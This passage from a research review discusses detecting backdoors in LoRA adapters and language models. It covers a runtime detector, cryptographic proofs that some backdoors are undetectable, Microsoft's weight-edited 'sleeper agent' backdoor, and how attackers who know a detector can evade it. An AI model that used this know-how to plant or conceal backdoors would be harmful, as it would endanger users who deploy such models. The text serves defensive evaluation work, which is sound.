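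Users can also keep checking after they deploy an adapter. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector that examines each incoming prompt and rejects it if the short vectors Ax, which the adapter's A matrices compute from their inputs x, have unusually concentrated spikes. By default, it monitors just 5% of the sites, chosen in advance for their stability, which would be about 10 of the 196 sites in Lelle's adapters. Monitoring this subset worked substantially better than monitoring every site, as one would expect if most sites contribute more noise than signal. LoRAScan's false positive rate is a share of prompts, so it can't be entered in the tables above.

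### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

The arithmetic holds only if a backdoor leaves some trace that a detector can measure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can avoid leaving such a trace in certain kinds of model, with separate results for auditors who can only run the model and for auditors who can read its weights.

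The first result applies to any machine learning model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature. An auditor who can only run the two models would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ, and forgery is assumed to be infeasible. This limits any behavioural check, including the second stage of a screening scheme, but the signature checker might still be visible in the weights.

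The second result covers an auditor who has everything, including the weights and the training data. It states that for any efficient algorithm D that reads the model and answers yes or no,

| Pr(D flags a backdoored model) − Pr(D flags a clean model) |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem's size. The two probabilities are the detector's true positive rate and its false positive rate, so no efficient detector can do noticeably better than chance, and its AUROC can't be noticeably above 0.5. Taking the mean or maximum over layers, or training a classifier on them, doesn't help, because the whole procedure is just another efficient algorithm.

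However, this second theorem covers only learning over random features, where the first layer has random weights that training never changes and only the output layer learns. The attacker draws the "random" weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. According to Khilar's summary, the networks have two layers, and the proofs assume that one of two problems is hard for any efficient algorithm: continuous learning with errors (telling a hidden periodic pattern from pure noise) or sparse principal component analysis (finding a faint direction that involves only a few of many variables). For an auditor with the weights, the theorem is much narrower than Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

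According to Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues later extended the result for auditors with the weights to pretrained image models, including vision transformers, whose design resembles that of language models. Bogdanov and colleagues have since proved a stronger kind of concealment for a class of deep feedforward networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't tell clean models from backdoored ones. If clean and backdoored weights have almost the same distribution, clean models must nearly always have inputs that would work as triggers too, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing one. None of these theorems, as Khilar describes them, covers a LoRA adapter for a language model.

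The results also imply that an auditor can't recover a working trigger where detection is infeasible, because finding one would reveal the backdoor.

### Whether poisoned training can hide a backdoor as well

Khilar replies that all these theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas most of the backdoors in detection studies come from training on poisoned examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this difference matters. To install a backdoor by training, the attacker shows the model examples with and without the trigger until it can tell them apart, so the training procedure is a learning algorithm for recognising the trigger. A signature checker is useful to an attacker because nobody can learn it from examples, which means poisoned training can't install one. By the same argument, an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger that training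 can install.

The argument offers an auditor less reassurance than it seems to. Detection that is possible in principle may still be beyond any existing detector or require too much computation. Khilar's description of the theorems also needs qualifying, because in the construction for random features the attacker can run the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Anyone who fine-tunes and publishes a model also controls those numbers.

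The reply also depends on how the attacker gets access. An attacker who uploads an adapter can write anything into the file, while one who slips poisoned examples into an honest developer's data set must rely on training to install the backdoor. Editing weights directly is practical. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor in a language model's weights without any training. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. The backdoor could be detected by comparing the weights with the originals, so it doesn't show that anyone can build the undetectable backdoors described by the theorems in a language model.

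Microsoft's advice on finding such edits also bears on the choice of combining rule. The company says ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of a million vectors by 1 unit, and an attacker moves ten of them by 20 units instead. The norm of the whole update rises by only 0.2%, but the largest change to any vector is 20 times the normal size. Taking the maximum change across vectors would therefore catch the edit easily, whereas the mean would barely change.

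### Detectors that informed attackers have not tested

Khilar's experiments showed that attackers who know how a detector works can defeat it without any measured loss in the backdoor's effectiveness. Reporting these failures makes the study more informative. A detection rate measured against attackers who don't know about the detector may not hold once a repository starts using it.

The published results for many detectors include no test against attackers who adapt to the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who does not adapt, so their perfect score applies only to that case. *LoRAScan* acknowledges that attackers might design around its findings, but its evaluation uses only public benchmarks and creates no new malicious adapters, so it apparently includes no adaptive attacker. Z-PEFT's results on PADBench have the same limitation, because Sun and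 colleagues made the benchmark's adapters before Z-PEFT existed. To test any of these detectors properly, researchers would have to train new backdoored models to evade that detector, then measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy as well as the detector's score.

Microsoft also recommends using advanced AI agents to inspect weights, and reports that the agents could identify edits Microsoft had made itself. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that the method would reliably catch an attacker "designing around the scanner". His objection is fair, and applies equally to a vendor's scanner and to most academic detectors.

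Some protections don't depend on recognising a backdoor. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe, and stressed the importance of knowing where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Checking that a stranger's adapter is unchanged helps little, because the stranger may have put the backdoor there. The user can still limit what a triggered model could do. Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions.
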